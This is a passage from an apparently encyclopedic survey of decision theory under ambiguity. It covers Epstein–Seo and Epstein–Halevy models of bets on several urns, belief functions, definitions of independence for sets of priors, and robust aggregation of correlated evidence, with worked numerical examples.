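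Under the maxmin rule, the axiom holds if and only if every distribution in the prior set is exchangeable. The proof uses the fact that a mixture is exactly as good as the acts in it only if they share a worst-case distribution. If an act has just one worst-case distribution, reordering the urns must therefore leave that distribution unchanged. Epstein and Seo show that these unique worst-case distributions generate the whole prior set. By de Finetti's theorem, each distribution in the set then represents a belief about a composition common to all the urns, so the person is certain that the urns have the same composition but may not know what it is.

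This certainty limits what the model can explain. If every urn has the same p, two draws match with probability p² + (1 − p)². For every distribution in the prior set, Epstein and Halevy therefore obtain

P(Same) = ∫ [p² + (1 − p)²] dμ(p) = ½ + 2 ∫ (p − ½)² dμ(p) ≥ ½.

A bet on Same is thus at least as good as a bet on a known 50–50 urn. A person with Ellsberg's aversion to ambiguity strictly prefers the known urn to R1, the bet on red from urn 1, and so must also prefer Same to R1. The model therefore cannot combine Ellsberg's pattern with One over Two, the preference for one-urn bets over two-urn bets. The argument requires only that a bet be at least as good as another if it is at least as likely to win under every distribution in the set, so it also applies to decision rules other than maxmin that meet this condition.

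Two over One causes no such difficulty. If p is either 0.3 in every urn or 0.7 in every urn, the maxmin rule values R1 and B1 at 0.3 each, Same at 0.58 and Different at 0.42.

The model still allows some dependence ambiguity. A common composition rules out a negative relation between the draws, but a person can be unsure how strongly they are positively related. Suppose someone knows that each urn yields red with probability 0.6, but not which of two possibilities holds. In the first, every urn is 60% red. In the second, the urns are all entirely red with probability 0.6 and all entirely black with probability 0.4. R1 is worth 0.6 and B1 is worth 0.4. The worst case for Same is the first possibility, which gives 0.52, and for Different it is the second, which gives 0. This person shows One over Two, but has no marginal ambiguity and so no Ellsberg aversion.

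### Urns that may differ in unrelated ways

Epstein and Seo's other 2010 model allows the urns to differ. Two acts do not *hedge* each other if any mixture of them is worth the average of their separate values. The model's main axiom, *Orthogonal Independence*, requires that two such acts still do not hedge each other after one multiplies both by the same act on other urns. To multiply acts, one treats their outcomes as chances of winning a prize and multiplies the chances. For example, the product of "red from urn 1" and "red from urn 3" wins only if both balls are red.

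Orthogonal Independence expresses the idea that what a person understands poorly about one urn has nothing to do with the others. Suppose a person knows that urn 3 will match exactly one of urns 1 and 2, but not which one. A bet that urns 1 and 3 will both yield red may then be impossible to win, and so may the same bet on urns 2 and 3, but they can't both be impossible. The two bets hedge each other because of how the urns are related, which violates the axiom.

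Another axiom, *Superconvexity*, strengthens Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion. Roughly, if someone can win from acts on later urns only when an earlier event also occurs, the benefit of mixing those acts must not fall as the earlier event becomes more likely. Epstein and Seo once believed that this axiom followed from the others, but they left the question open.

With indifference to reordering, these axioms characterise the maxmin preferences that have the form

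U(f) = ∫ V(f) dμ(V).

Each V is a maxmin value that treats the urns symmetrically and satisfies V(f · g) = V(f) × V(g) whenever f and g depend on different urns. Epstein and Seo call V an *IID utility*, where IID means "independently and indistinguishably distributed" rather than the usual "independently and identically distributed". The distribution μ is unique and describes beliefs about what the urns have in common. Each V represents ambiguity about how the urns differ.

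A bet on repeated success can therefore be worth more than it would be if the draws were independent. If R1 is worth x, a bet on red from both urns is worth at least x², because the average of the square of V(R1) is at least the square of the average of V(R1). A common unknown p has the same effect in de Finetti's model.

In one example of an IID utility, which Epstein and Seo adapt from Walley and Terrence Fine, each urn has its own chance of red and the draws are independent. The earlier example of Two over One, with chances from 0.3 to 0.7, had a prior set of this kind. So allowing the compositions to differ is not enough to produce One over Two.

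Orthogonal Independence also excludes the cases that Bauch and Hartmann study, in which a person knows the marginals but not the dependence. Suppose each of three urns is known to yield red with probability one half, and the prior set contains every joint distribution with these marginals. Consider the events "red from urn 1", "black from urn 2" and "red from urn 3". For each pair, the lowest probability that both events happen is 0. Orthogonal Independence would require a single distribution to give all three pairs probability 0, making the events mutually exclusive. This is impossible because their probabilities add up to 1.5.

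The restriction applies to smaller prior sets as well. Epstein and Seo prove that a person who satisfies their axioms and perceives no ambiguity about a single urn must maximise expected utility for all acts. For an IID utility with a known 50–50 chance in each urn, this follows from the product rule, which gives each of the four colour combinations a minimum probability of 0.25. These minimums add up to 1, so each combination must have a probability of exactly 0.25. Dependence ambiguity can therefore appear in this model only together with marginal ambiguity, whereas Bauch and Hartmann's axioms exclude marginal ambiguity.

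Neither of the 2010 models allows for both doubt about the common composition and unexplained differences between the urns. Epstein and Seo suggested a formula that allows for both, in which the person takes the lowest value of ∫ V(f) dμ(V) over a set of distributions μ. They did not find axioms for it.

### Leaving some outcomes undetermined

Little is known about IID utilities in general, so it is hard to say what a person with these preferences thinks the urns have in common. Epstein and Seo (2015), in *Exchangeable capacities, parameters and incomplete theories*, give a more concrete model based on *belief functions*. A belief function divides a total weight of 1 among sets of outcomes. Weight on a set with several outcomes means that one of them will occur, but the person has no idea which. The value of a bet is the total weight on sets in which every outcome wins the bet.

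Suppose each urn is surely red with weight 0.4, surely black with weight 0.4 and undetermined with weight 0.2. R1 is then worth 0.4, because it is certain to win only if urn 1 is surely red. For bets on two urns, Epstein and Seo multiply the weights but make no assumption about how undetermined outcomes turn out:

| | Urn 2 surely red (0.4) | Urn 2 surely black (0.4) | Urn 2 undetermined (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
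| **Urn 1 surely red (0.4)** | Same: 0.16 | Different: 0.16 | Open: 0.08 |
| **Urn 1 surely black (0.4)** | Different: 0.16 | Same: 0.16 | Open: 0.08 |
| **Urn 1 undetermined (0.2)** | Open: 0.08 | Open: 0.08 | Open: 0.04 |

Same is certain to win in two of the nine cells, so it is worth 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. This agrees with the formula in the 2015 paper, which adds the squares of the values of R1 and B1. Different is also worth 0.32, and the remaining 0.36 counts towards neither bet. The person prefers one-urn bets to two-urn bets, and also prefers a known 50% chance to R1. The model therefore produces both One over Two and Ellsberg's pattern, a combination that is impossible if all the urns are certain to have the same composition.

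The lower probability that a belief function produces is convex, so the Choquet and maxmin rules agree. The prior set contains every joint distribution that gives each event at least the weight in the table. In all three models below, the probability of red from one urn can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, but the two-urn bets have different values:

| Prior set | R1 and B1 | Same | Different | Pattern |
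|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One composition for all urns** | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.48 | Two over One |
| **Separate compositions, independent draws** | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 | Two over One |
| **Belief function** | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 | One over Two |

Epstein and Seo describe how such beliefs about urns might arise. An administrator puts the same group of balls in every urn, and the remaining balls vary in a way the player does not understand. In the example, each urn of 100 balls would contain 40 red balls, 40 black balls and 20 of unknown colour.

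But this story does not justify a value as low as 0.32. If someone fills the urns first and then draws independently from each, Same has a probability of at least 0.48, however the contents are related. For the probability to be as low as 0.32, the colour of an unknown ball in one urn would have to depend on which ball comes out of the other. A player who values Same at 0.32 must therefore doubt that the draws are independent, or be more cautious than the description of the urns warrants.

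The model fits Epstein and Seo's example of market entry better. In each of many markets, two firms decide whether to enter, and entry pays only if both firms enter and their costs are low. In a fraction η of markets, it is an equilibrium for both firms to enter and also for neither to enter. In the remaining markets, no firm enters. A government may know η but have no theory of which equilibrium the firms will settle on. The outcome in one market could well depend on conditions in another, so the government has reason to consider all the joint distributions that the belief function allows.

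### The axioms and their limits

The belief-function model has three axioms. The person values acts by the Choquet rule with some belief function, and is indifferent to reordering the urns in any bet. Under the remaining axiom, *Weak Orthogonal Independence*, a preference between two bets must survive mixing each of them, half and half, with a third bet on different urns. Epstein and Seo prove that these axioms hold if and only if the person's belief function κ has the form

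κ = ∫ (ν ⊗ ν ⊗ …) dμ(ν),

where ν is a belief function for one urn and the product follows the rule in the table. The distribution μ is unique, and de Finetti's theorem is the special case in which each ν is an ordinary probability distribution. With two colours, ν amounts to an interval for the probability of red. The urns therefore have a common interval but not necessarily a common composition.

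Weak Orthogonal Independence rules out ambiguity about the common interval. Suppose a person knows that the urns are either all entirely red or all entirely black, but has no idea which. A bet on red from urn 1 and a bet on black from urn 2 hedge each other perfectly, although they concern different urns. If the person strictly prefers a coin toss between these bets to either bet alone, they violate the axiom. Their preference fits the model with a set of priors on a common composition.

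The belief-function model also cannot produce Two over One. A person who strictly preferred both two-urn bets would have to value Same and Different together more than R1 and B1 together. If an urn is surely red with weight r and surely black with weight b, R1 and B1 together are worth r + b. Same is worth r² + b² and Different is worth 2rb, so together they are worth (r + b)². This cannot exceed r + b, because r + b is at most 1, and averaging over μ does not change this.

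This kind of ambiguity can remove the benefit of diversification for an investor. Suppose the value of each share relative to a safe asset rises by a + $10 if its urn yields red and by a − $10 if it yields black, with the weights from the table. The lowest expected gain is a − $2 and the highest is a + $2. An investor offered a single share neither buys nor shorts it if a is between −$2 and $2. Epstein and Seo show that the same condition applies to each share when there are many, provided the investor's utility is concave. Spreading money over 1,000 shares does not help because all the undetermined outcomes could be bad at once.

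### What observing more urns can teach

In de Finetti's model, a person who sees enough draws normally becomes certain of p. Epstein and Seo's 2010 paper shows how learning changes when urns may differ, and the same method applies to belief functions. The person updates μ by Bayes' rule but never tries to learn about the unexplained differences. An interval does not determine how likely a given sample is, so the person must also choose a likelihood. This procedure keeps choices consistent over time when the person learns from some urns and later bets on different ones.

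Suppose the interval for red is either 0.4 to 0.6 or 0.3 to 0.7, and the person initially thinks these equally likely. For each interval, the person chooses a likelihood that spreads the long-run frequency of red evenly over it. If the observed frequency settles at 0.55, both intervals remain possible. The narrower interval is half as wide, so its likelihood gives the observed frequency twice the density. Its probability therefore rises to 2/3 and stays there, however many more urns the person observes. Even someone certain that the interval is 0.4 to 0.6 would not know the probability of red in the next urn.

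### Resolving the uncertainty in layers

Epstein and Halevy (2014), in *No Two Experiments Are Identical*, tested several generalisations of de Finetti's model against their laboratory results. One of them could account for how often each choice occurred, but the models struggled to explain which choices went together. Epstein and Halevy therefore developed an alternative in which the person assigns ordinary probabilities but has a different attitude to each source of uncertainty. In the version that Epstein and Halevy later used for urns with two balls each, the uncertainty resolves in three stages:

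1. *Relation*: the urns are either identical or complementary, with equal probability. If the proportion of red in urn 1 is p, it is p in urn 2 if they are identical and 1 − p if they are complementary. The urns would be complementary if, for instance, someone divided two red and two black balls between them.
2. *Composition*: p is 0, ½ or 1, with equal probability.
3. *Draw*: someone draws a ball from each urn, independently and with odds that are now known.

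The person works backwards. Once the relation and p are known, each bet has a known chance of winning:

| | p = 0 | p = ½ | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1, either relation** | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| **Same, identical urns** | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| **Same, complementary urns** | 0 | ½ | 0 |

For each relation, the person applies a utility function u₂ to these chances, averages over p and converts the result back into an equivalent known chance. The person then combines the two equivalent chances in the same way with another function, u₁. If c₁ and c₂ are the equivalent chances for identical and complementary urns, the value of the bet is

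U = u₁⁻¹(½ u₁(c₁) + ½ u₁(c₂)).

The curvature of u₂ represents aversion to uncertainty about the composition, and that of u₁ represents aversion to uncertainty about the relation.

Let u₂ be the square root. R1 is then equivalent to a known chance of ((0 + √½ + 1)/3)² ≈ 0.32, whatever the relation. This is less than 0.5, so the person shows Ellsberg's pattern. Same is equivalent to 0.81 if the urns are identical and 0.06 if they are complementary. Different has these two values the other way round, so its overall value is the same:

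| u₁ | R1 and B1 | Same and Different | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | 0.32 | 0.43 | Two over One |
| **Square root** | 0.32 | 0.32 | Indifference |
| **Fourth root** | 0.32 | 0.27 | One over Two |

In the middle row, the person dislikes both kinds of uncertainty equally, so only the overall probabilities of the winning chances matter. Every bet has a winning chance of 0, ½ or 1, each with probability 1/3. If u₁ is more concave than u₂, the person dislikes uncertainty about the relation more and prefers one-urn bets. If u₁ and u₂ have equal curvature, the layered model becomes a case of the smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji.

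The layered model can thus combine Ellsberg aversion with either One over Two or Two over One by changing only u₁. It can also represent people who think one relation more likely. Someone who is nearly certain that the urns are complementary prefers Different to R1 and R1 to Same, and may still be averse to ambiguity about the composition. The model applies directly to bets for money, while Epstein and Seo's axioms concern acts with lotteries as outcomes, which Epstein and Halevy regard as less natural objects of choice.

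The layered model averages over the possibilities, so improving a bet in any of them raises its value. It has a set of possible joint distributions, but it is not a maxmin model. The two relations and three compositions give five different distributions, because both urns are half red when p = ½, whatever the relation. The maxmin rule would value all four bets at 0 over this set, since each is certain to lose under at least one distribution.

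No other prior set would turn it into a maxmin model either. With u₂ as the square root, R1 is exactly as good as a known chance of about 0.324. Mixing each of them half and half with a certain win raises the known chance to 0.662 and gives R1 chances of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which together are as good as a known chance of about 0.736. Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence axiom requires the two mixtures to be equally good, so the preferences violate it.

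The drawback of this flexibility is that Epstein and Halevy specify the layers and the possible relations instead of deriving them from choices. The order of the layers also matters. If the person applied the fourth root to the relation separately for each p, and then the square root to the composition, Same would be worth 0.16 instead of 0.27. Nothing in the description of the urns favors one order over the other, so a person's apparent aversion to each source of uncertainty depends partly on the order the theorist assumes.

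## Separating the two ambiguities when both are present

Epstein and Halevy separate ambiguity about each urn from ambiguity about how the urns are related by putting the two in different layers of their model. A multiple-priors model has only one set of joint distributions, so one has to work out from that set how much of a person's caution concerns the marginals and how much concerns dependence. The marginal part is easy to define, since one can list the marginals of every prior. The dependence part is harder, because it requires a way to compare the dependence in two priors whose marginals differ.

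### Four prior sets for the same two urns

Consider again the bets on two urns, valued by the maxmin rule, with four different prior sets:

| Prior set | R1 and B1 | Same and Different | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing ambiguous:** each urn half red, draws independent | 0.50 | 0.50 | Indifference |
| **Marginals only:** chance of red from 0.4 to 0.6 in each urn, draws independent | 0.40 | 0.48 | Two over One |
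| **Dependence only:** each urn half red, P(Same) from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.30 | One over Two |
| **Both:** chance of red from 0.4 to 0.6 in each urn, any dependence | 0.40 | 0 | One over Two |

The worst cases for Same match those in the earlier examples. In the second row, one urn is at 0.4 and the other at 0.6. In the last row, the two balls always differ.

The values of R1 and B1 depend only on the marginals, so comparing them with bets on an urn known to be half red detects marginal ambiguity, whatever the person thinks about dependence. Comparing Same and Different with the known urn does not isolate ambiguity about dependence, because both fall below 0.5 in the second row, where the draws are certainly independent.

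Subtraction doesn't separate the two ambiguities either, because the result depends on which one is introduced first. Same is worth 0.50 less in the last row than in the first. If the marginal ambiguity is introduced first, it accounts for 0.02 of the fall and dependence accounts for the other 0.48. If the dependence ambiguity is introduced first, it accounts for the whole fall, since it reduces the value of Same to 0 on its own.

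The table also shows why One over Two is only a relative test. The pattern appears in the last two rows, although R1 is ambiguous in only one of them. A person can also have a good deal of dependence ambiguity and still show Two over One. Suppose that in the second row P(Same) could be up to 0.06 higher or lower than independence implies. Same and Different would each be worth 0.42, still more than 0.40.

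If P(Same) could instead be up to 0.08 higher or lower, all four bets would be worth 0.40. This person would be indifferent among them, like the person in the first row, but only because two ambiguities happen to offset each other. We can distinguish the two people using the known urn, because only the second would strictly prefer a known 50% chance to any of the four bets.

Under the maxmin rule, the values of the bets allow a stricter test. Suppose a bet on either colour from either urn is worth ℓ, so that every prior gives each urn a chance of red between ℓ and 1 − ℓ. For any prior,

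P(Same) = (the value under independence with the same marginals) + 2a,

where a is the covariance between the two draws. The first term is never below 2ℓ(1 − ℓ). If Same is worth less than that, the prior set must contain a distribution with negative dependence. By the same argument, if Different is worth less, the set must contain one with positive dependence. When ℓ = 0.4, the threshold is 0.48, so the test detects the dependence ambiguity of both people in the last two paragraphs, which One over Two misses. It can't prove that dependence ambiguity is absent, because a set can contain dependent distributions that are never the worst case for either bet.

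### Mixtures of independent products

A more direct approach would be to recover the prior set and check whether every distribution in it is an independent product. This fails because mixtures of products are usually not products. Take one distribution in which each urn independently yields red with probability 0.4 and another in which each does so with probability 0.6. In an equal mixture of the two, each urn yields red with probability 0.5, but both yield red with probability

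½ × 0.16 + ½ × 0.36 = 0.26,

and independence would give 0.25.

Adding this mixture to the prior set does not change any choice. An act's expected utility under the mixture is the average of its expected utilities under the two products, so it is never lower than both. The maxmin rule therefore gives the same values for a set of independent products and for its *convex hull*, which is the set with all mixtures added. Couso, Moral and Walley (1999), in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities*, make the same point about a person's willingness to accept bets. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem uses the convex set to represent a person's preferences, so the prior set of someone who is certain that the draws are independent contains many dependent distributions.

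The mixtures can introduce more dependence when the marginals are more ambiguous. If the chance of red ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 in each urn, the mixtures in which both urns are half red give "both red" a probability between 0.24 and 0.26. With a range from 0.3 to 0.7, the probability lies between 0.21 and 0.29. If the chance of red can be anything from 0 to 1, the hull contains every joint distribution, because the four most extreme products each put all the probability on one pair of colours. A maxmin decision maker who is sure of independence but knows nothing about either urn then makes the same choices as one who knows nothing at all, so their choices can't show which of them is unsure about dependence.

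*Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) distinguishes two readings of the set, and the meaning of the mixtures depends on which one applies. If the set lists candidates for one true distribution, it makes sense to require every candidate to be a product. If the set only represents the person's uncertainty, this requirement is excessive, because it distinguishes a set from its convex hull even though the person behaves the same way with either.

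One compromise is to require only the extreme points of the set to be products, which Couso and colleagues call *independence in the selection*. This still allows a very close link between the urns. In their example, 20 balls in two urns are either all red or all white. Each possibility gives a product distribution because the colour of each draw is certain, but the first ball reveals the colour of the second.

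In a milder version, the first urn holds five red balls, two white and three of unknown colour, and the second holds three red, three white and four unknown. If all seven unknown balls share one colour, the probability of drawing white from the first urn and red from the second is either 0.14 or 0.15. If the unknown balls can differ in colour, the probability ranges from 0.06 to 0.35. In both cases the draws are independent given the urns' contents, but when the unknown balls share a colour, the person also knows something about how the two marginals are related.

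The convexity problem arises only if both marginals are ambiguous. Suppose urn 2 is known to be half red, and take two priors that treat the urns as independent, one with probability 0.4 of red in urn 1 and the other with 0.6. An equal mixture of them also treats the urns as independent, with probability 0.5 of red in urn 1. The set of products is already convex, and its mixtures add no dependence.

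### Keeping dependence the same when the marginals change

One might call a set of priors separable if it combines every pair of marginals from one list with every kind of dependence from a second list. This definition assumes that "the same dependence" has a meaning when the marginals differ.

Suppose fire and flood each have probability 0.1 and occur together with probability 0.05. A new sea wall then halves the probability of a flood to 0.05. The owner and the insurer agree that the wall has not changed how fire and flood depend on each other. The new probability that both occur, and the expected payout of the $500,000 contract that covers either disaster, depend on what they take this to mean:

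| What stays the same | Value before the wall | P(both) with the wall | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Covariance** | 0.04 | 0.045 | $52,500 |
| **Correlation coefficient** | 0.44 | 0.034 | $58,000 |
| **Odds ratio** | 17 | 0.029 | $60,500 |
| **Copula** | not unique | 0 to 0.05 | $50,000 to $75,000 |

Before the wall, the expected payout was $75,000. The wall therefore saves the insurer $22,500 on the first reading, $14,500 on the third, and possibly nothing on the last.

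For two binary risks, the covariance is the number a in the dependence structure of Bauch and Hartmann. It is convenient because its effect on expected utility does not depend on the marginals, although its possible range does. In another of their examples, a government's reform succeeds only if the opposition supports it and the public mobilises only weakly against it, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/4. The covariance can then be at most 1/12, or about 0.083, compared with 0.09 for fire and flood without the wall. If a better wall reduced the probability of a flood to 0.02, a covariance of 0.04 would be impossible, because the two disasters cannot coincide more often than floods occur. A correlation of 0.44 would also be slightly too high.

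The *odds ratio* is

P(both) × P(neither) / (P(fire only) × P(flood only)).

Before the wall, the odds ratio is (0.05 × 0.85) / (0.05 × 0.05) = 17, so the odds of a fire are 17 times as high when there is a flood as when there is none. With the better wall, an odds ratio of 17 gives P(both) = 0.0125. Every positive odds ratio is possible at every pair of marginals strictly between 0 and 1, so one can combine any range of such marginals with any range of positive odds ratios, which is impossible with covariances. However, larger tables need several odds ratios, and the convexity problem remains because the distributions with an odds ratio of 1 are exactly the independent products.

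Statisticians who work with continuous quantities usually prefer a *copula*, which is a joint distribution of two variables that are each uniform between 0 and 1. Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution function H with marginal distribution functions F and G has the form

H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y))

for some copula C. If F and G are continuous, C is unique, so one can change the marginals and keep the copula. This suits asset returns, and André and Tavin (2023), in *Robust Portfolio Allocation Under Dependence Uncertainty*, use copulas to describe an investor who is unsure how returns depend on each other.

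With discrete outcomes, the joint distribution determines C only at the values that F and G take. For fire and flood, the only informative point is C(0.1, 0.1) = 0.05. With the wall, we need C(0.1, 0.05), and copulas that agree at the first point can give anything from 0 to 0.05 at the second. The new marginals alone allow the same range, so the old table does not narrow it.

The gap in the mathematics corresponds to the practical question of which floods the wall stops. Before the wall, half of all floods came with a fire. The wall stops half of all floods, and these may be exactly the ones that came with a fire or exactly the others. If it instead stops half of each kind, P(both) falls to 0.025, which matches none of the first three rows. Choosing a measure of dependence therefore involves an assumption about what causes the marginals to change.

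The same difficulty affects the four prior sets above. Suppose we combine the marginals of the second row with the dependence of the third, where P(Same) runs from 0.3 to 0.7 for two half-red urns. Same is worth 0.28 if we carry the dependence over to other marginals by covariance and 0.29 if we use odds ratios, but it can be worth as little as 0.10 if we use copulas.

### What independence means for a set of priors

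Independence at least has a fixed meaning for a single distribution: the covariance is 0 and the odds ratio is 1, whatever the marginals. For a set of distributions there are several competing definitions. Couso and colleagues compare them using the two urns with partly unknown contents described above, where the chance of red lies between 0.5 and 0.8 in the first and between 0.3 and 0.7 in the second. Each definition takes the largest set of joint distributions that fits the marginals and a particular idea of independence:

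- *Strong independence*: someone draws from the two urns independently, and any composition of one can go with any composition of the other. The set is the convex hull of all the independent products. Gilboa and Schmeidler define the independent product of two sets of priors in the same way.
- *Epistemic independence*: learning the colour of either ball leaves the range of probabilities for the other unchanged. This is the notion that Peter Walley favours.
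- *Epistemic irrelevance*: the same condition in one direction only. For example, the colour of the first ball may decide which of two other urns, with possibly different contents, supplies the second.
- *Random set independence*: the draws are independent, but balls of unknown colour are still unpainted, and someone paints them after the draw by an unknown method.
- *Unknown interaction*: the person knows the range of each marginal and nothing about how the draws are related.

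Epstein and Seo's belief-function model uses random set independence. This rule provides an explanation, which their urns lacked, of how the colours of two balls could be related, because a painter who sees both balls can make their colours depend on each other.

The next table gives the values of the two-urn bets when the chance of red lies between 0.4 and 0.6 in both urns. It also gives the range that Couso and colleagues found for their urns. Random set independence here assumes that the draw from each urn is surely red with weight 0.4 and surely black with weight 0.4.

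| Definition | Value of Same and of Different | P(Same) in the example of Couso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong independence** | 0.48 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| **Epistemic independence** | 0.40 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| **Epistemic irrelevance** | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| **Random set independence** | 0.32 | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| **Unknown interaction** | 0 | 0 to 1 |

R1 is worth 0.40 in every row. "Both red" is worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 under every definition except unknown interaction, so we cannot distinguish those definitions with a bet on one particular pair of colours. We can use Same to distinguish them because it wins on two pairs.

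In 1997, Paolo Ghirardato studied the corresponding problem for the Choquet rule. Multiplying the lower probabilities of two risks fixes the lower probability of "both red" but not that of Same, so many products are possible. He narrowed them down by requiring that the value of any act in a certain class not depend on which risk one averages over first.

Epistemic independence makes all four bets equally good, so it is a natural case of the hidden indifference described earlier. The worst case for Same is a distribution in which both urns are half red and the colours match with probability 0.4. The draws are dependent, but seeing the first ball only changes the chance that the second is red to 0.4 or 0.6, which the person already considered possible. Someone can therefore sincerely say that they would learn nothing about one ball from seeing the other and still have dependent priors.

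#### An argument from what happens after the first draw

Strong independence can lead to preference reversals, even for urns, where it seems the obvious choice. A person who values Same at 0.48 chooses it over a known 45% chance of the prize. Someone then draws the first ball from urn 1. If it is red, Same becomes a bet on red from urn 2, and if it is black, a bet on black. Either bet is worth 0.40, so the person now prefers the 45% chance whichever colour was drawn.

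Under epistemic independence, Same is worth 0.40 both before and after the draw, but in general the two values can differ. In Couso and colleagues' example, Same is worth 0.32 at first and 0.30 after the first ball, again whatever its colour. Epistemic irrelevance gives 0.30 at both points, but it treats the urns asymmetrically, and a similar mismatch can arise if the person sees the second ball first. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020) prove in *On stochastic independence under ambiguity* that, under their assumptions, ambiguity-averse preferences cannot be consistent over time for both orders of learning.

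Couso, Moral and Walley disagree about which definition of independence is most useful when there is no known random mechanism. Walley prefers the epistemic definitions because they have a simple meaning in terms of bets and assume nothing about mechanisms. Couso and Moral think strong independence applies if causally unrelated processes produce the two outcomes. All three accept that nobody has yet justified strong independence by behaviour alone when no random mechanism is known. For actual urns with fixed contents, they agree on strong independence or one of its refinements, such as *repetition independence*, where both urns have the same composition.

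#### Testing for independence with choices

Ceron and Vergopoulos discuss an axiom that comes close to testing for independence. Under this axiom, if a bet on one risk is as good as some outcome x, then a contract that gives the bet in one state of the other risk and x in every other state must also be as good as x. Suppose R2, the bet on red from urn 2, is as good as a known 40% chance, and a contract gives R2 if the first ball is red and the 40% chance if it is black. The contract is worth 0.40 under strong, epistemic and one-way independence. Its value falls to 0.35 with random sets and to 0.16 with unknown interaction, because the person fears that urn 2 yields black precisely when the contract depends on it.

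The axiom therefore detects some doubts about dependence but does not distinguish between the strong and epistemic definitions. Bauch and Hartmann's Subspace Separation does not distinguish between them either. It reduces the prior set to a single independent product when the marginals are known, but when the marginals are ambiguous, both definitions satisfy it and the ambiguity remains. In Truman Bewley's model, a person prefers one act to another only if it has higher expected utility under every prior. Pejsachowicz (2016), in *Stochastic Independence under Knightian Uncertainty*, finds that the usual independence axiom is also compatible with more than one model of independent beliefs in this setting. Pejsachowicz obtains a unique one, for both Bewley's model and the maxmin rule, by introducing the *product equivalent* of an act.

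Strong and epistemic independence coincide if one of the marginals is known. For a fair coin, epistemic independence requires the chance of heads to be one half after red and one half after black, which makes every prior a product. Peter Klibanoff examined this case in 2001, asking what it takes for a person to treat a randomising device as independent of an ambiguous risk. He found that a wide range of ambiguity-averse maxmin preferences satisfy the condition, but an uncertainty-averse person who follows the Choquet rule can satisfy it only by maximising expected utility.

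### Leaving both the marginals and the dependence open

Unknown interaction is the largest of these sets, and it has a use in decisions that rely on several sources of evidence. de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, study someone who sees a signal from each of several sources and wants the strategy with the best worst-case payoff. In their terms, a source is an *experiment*, which gives the probability of each signal in each state. For source j, the person considers a convex set 𝒫ⱼ of possible experiments. The set of joint experiments is then

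𝒥(𝒫₁, …, 𝒫ₘ) = all P such that, for every source j, the marginal of P for j belongs to 𝒫ⱼ.

If each 𝒫ⱼ has a single member, only dependence is ambiguous.

Their example is a health agency that must decide which patients should get a new Covid treatment. Half the patients have Covid and gain 30 from the treatment, and the others have flu and lose 20. Cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and fever occurs in 50% of Covid cases and 10% of flu cases. Treating everyone who coughs gives an average payoff of ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 8.5, and treating everyone with a fever gives 6.5. No one has studied the two symptoms together.

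No rule that combines the symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5. To see why, suppose every patient with a fever also coughs, which these figures allow. Then 40% of Covid patients and 40% of flu patients cough without a fever, so treating that group is still worthwhile. Patients who do not cough have no fever either, and most of them have flu. Even an agency that knew all this would do best to treat exactly the patients who cough, and would get 8.5.

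De Oliveira and colleagues prove that, with two states and two actions, this conclusion also holds when the marginals are ambiguous. The best guarantee is still the highest one that any single source offers. If the agency knows only that between 70% and 90% of Covid patients cough, the guarantee from coughs drops to ½(0.7 × 30 − 0.5 × 20) = 5.5, and the agency should switch to fevers.

In this problem the two ambiguities affect the agency's decision separately, even though its payoff does not split into two parts. The agency relies on one symptom because it is unsure about the dependence, and its doubt about the marginals determines which one. This result requires allowing every possible dependence. It also doesn't extend to richer choices. With a second treatment designed for flu, the agency should use both symptoms even if it knows the marginals exactly.

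### Designs that isolate dependence

The cleanest way to isolate dependence ambiguity is to tell people the marginals but not how the risks are related. One can do this by adapting a procedure that Couso and colleagues mention. Each of two urns holds ten balls numbered from 1 to 10, five red and five black, and a single random number selects a ball from both. The player does not know which numbers are red in which urn. R1 and B1 now each have a known 50% chance of winning. If k numbers are red in both urns, k are also black in both, so P(Same) is k/5, which can be any multiple of 1/5 from 0 to 1.

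The one-urn bets now involve no ambiguity, so a player who strictly prefers R1 to Same and B1 to Different is averse to dependence ambiguity in an absolute sense. This is the same test as Ellsberg's, with Same and Different in place of red and black.

Disclosing one of the marginals is enough to separate the two ambiguities. Suppose urn 2 is half red and urn 1 has an unknown chance p of red. If the draws are independent, P(Same) = ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½ for every p, so ambiguity about urn 1 lowers the value of R1 but doesn't affect Same or Different. Under the maxmin rule, a person who values both Same and Different below 0.5 must therefore be uncertain how the draws are related. This design also avoids the convexity problem and the choice between strong and epistemic independence.

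A useful control instead fixes the link and leaves the marginal ambiguous. Someone draws a ball from an urn of unknown composition, returns it, mixes the balls and draws again. As in the earlier case of a common composition, if the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.6, Same is worth 0.50 and Different is worth 0.48. A much lower value for either would suggest that the player distrusts the procedure or is not following the maxmin rule.

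Both of Epstein and Halevy's urns have unknown compositions, so neither of the first two designs describes their experiment. The threshold 2ℓ(1 − ℓ) could still be applied to urns like theirs, but a ranking of the bets would not be enough. For each bet, the experimenter would have to find what known chance of winning the same prize the player considers exactly as good as the bet.

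## Whether mixing bets on different risks reduces ambiguity

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty-aversion axiom, a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. This is easy to accept for bets on red and black from Ellsberg's unknown urn, because the bets hedge each other. It is less obvious for bets on two different risks, because the mixture depends on both risks and the decision maker may not know how they are related.

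### Heo's objection

Heo (2021), in *Essays On Economic Behavior Under Uncertainty*, argues that people may avoid acts that depend on many issues (which other authors call risks or factors), because forming a joint belief about several issues can be harder than forming a separate belief about each. According to Ellis's summary of a 2020 manuscript by Heo, such a person may violate uncertainty aversion by strictly preferring an act that depends on one issue to a mixture of that act with an equally good one that depends on another issue.

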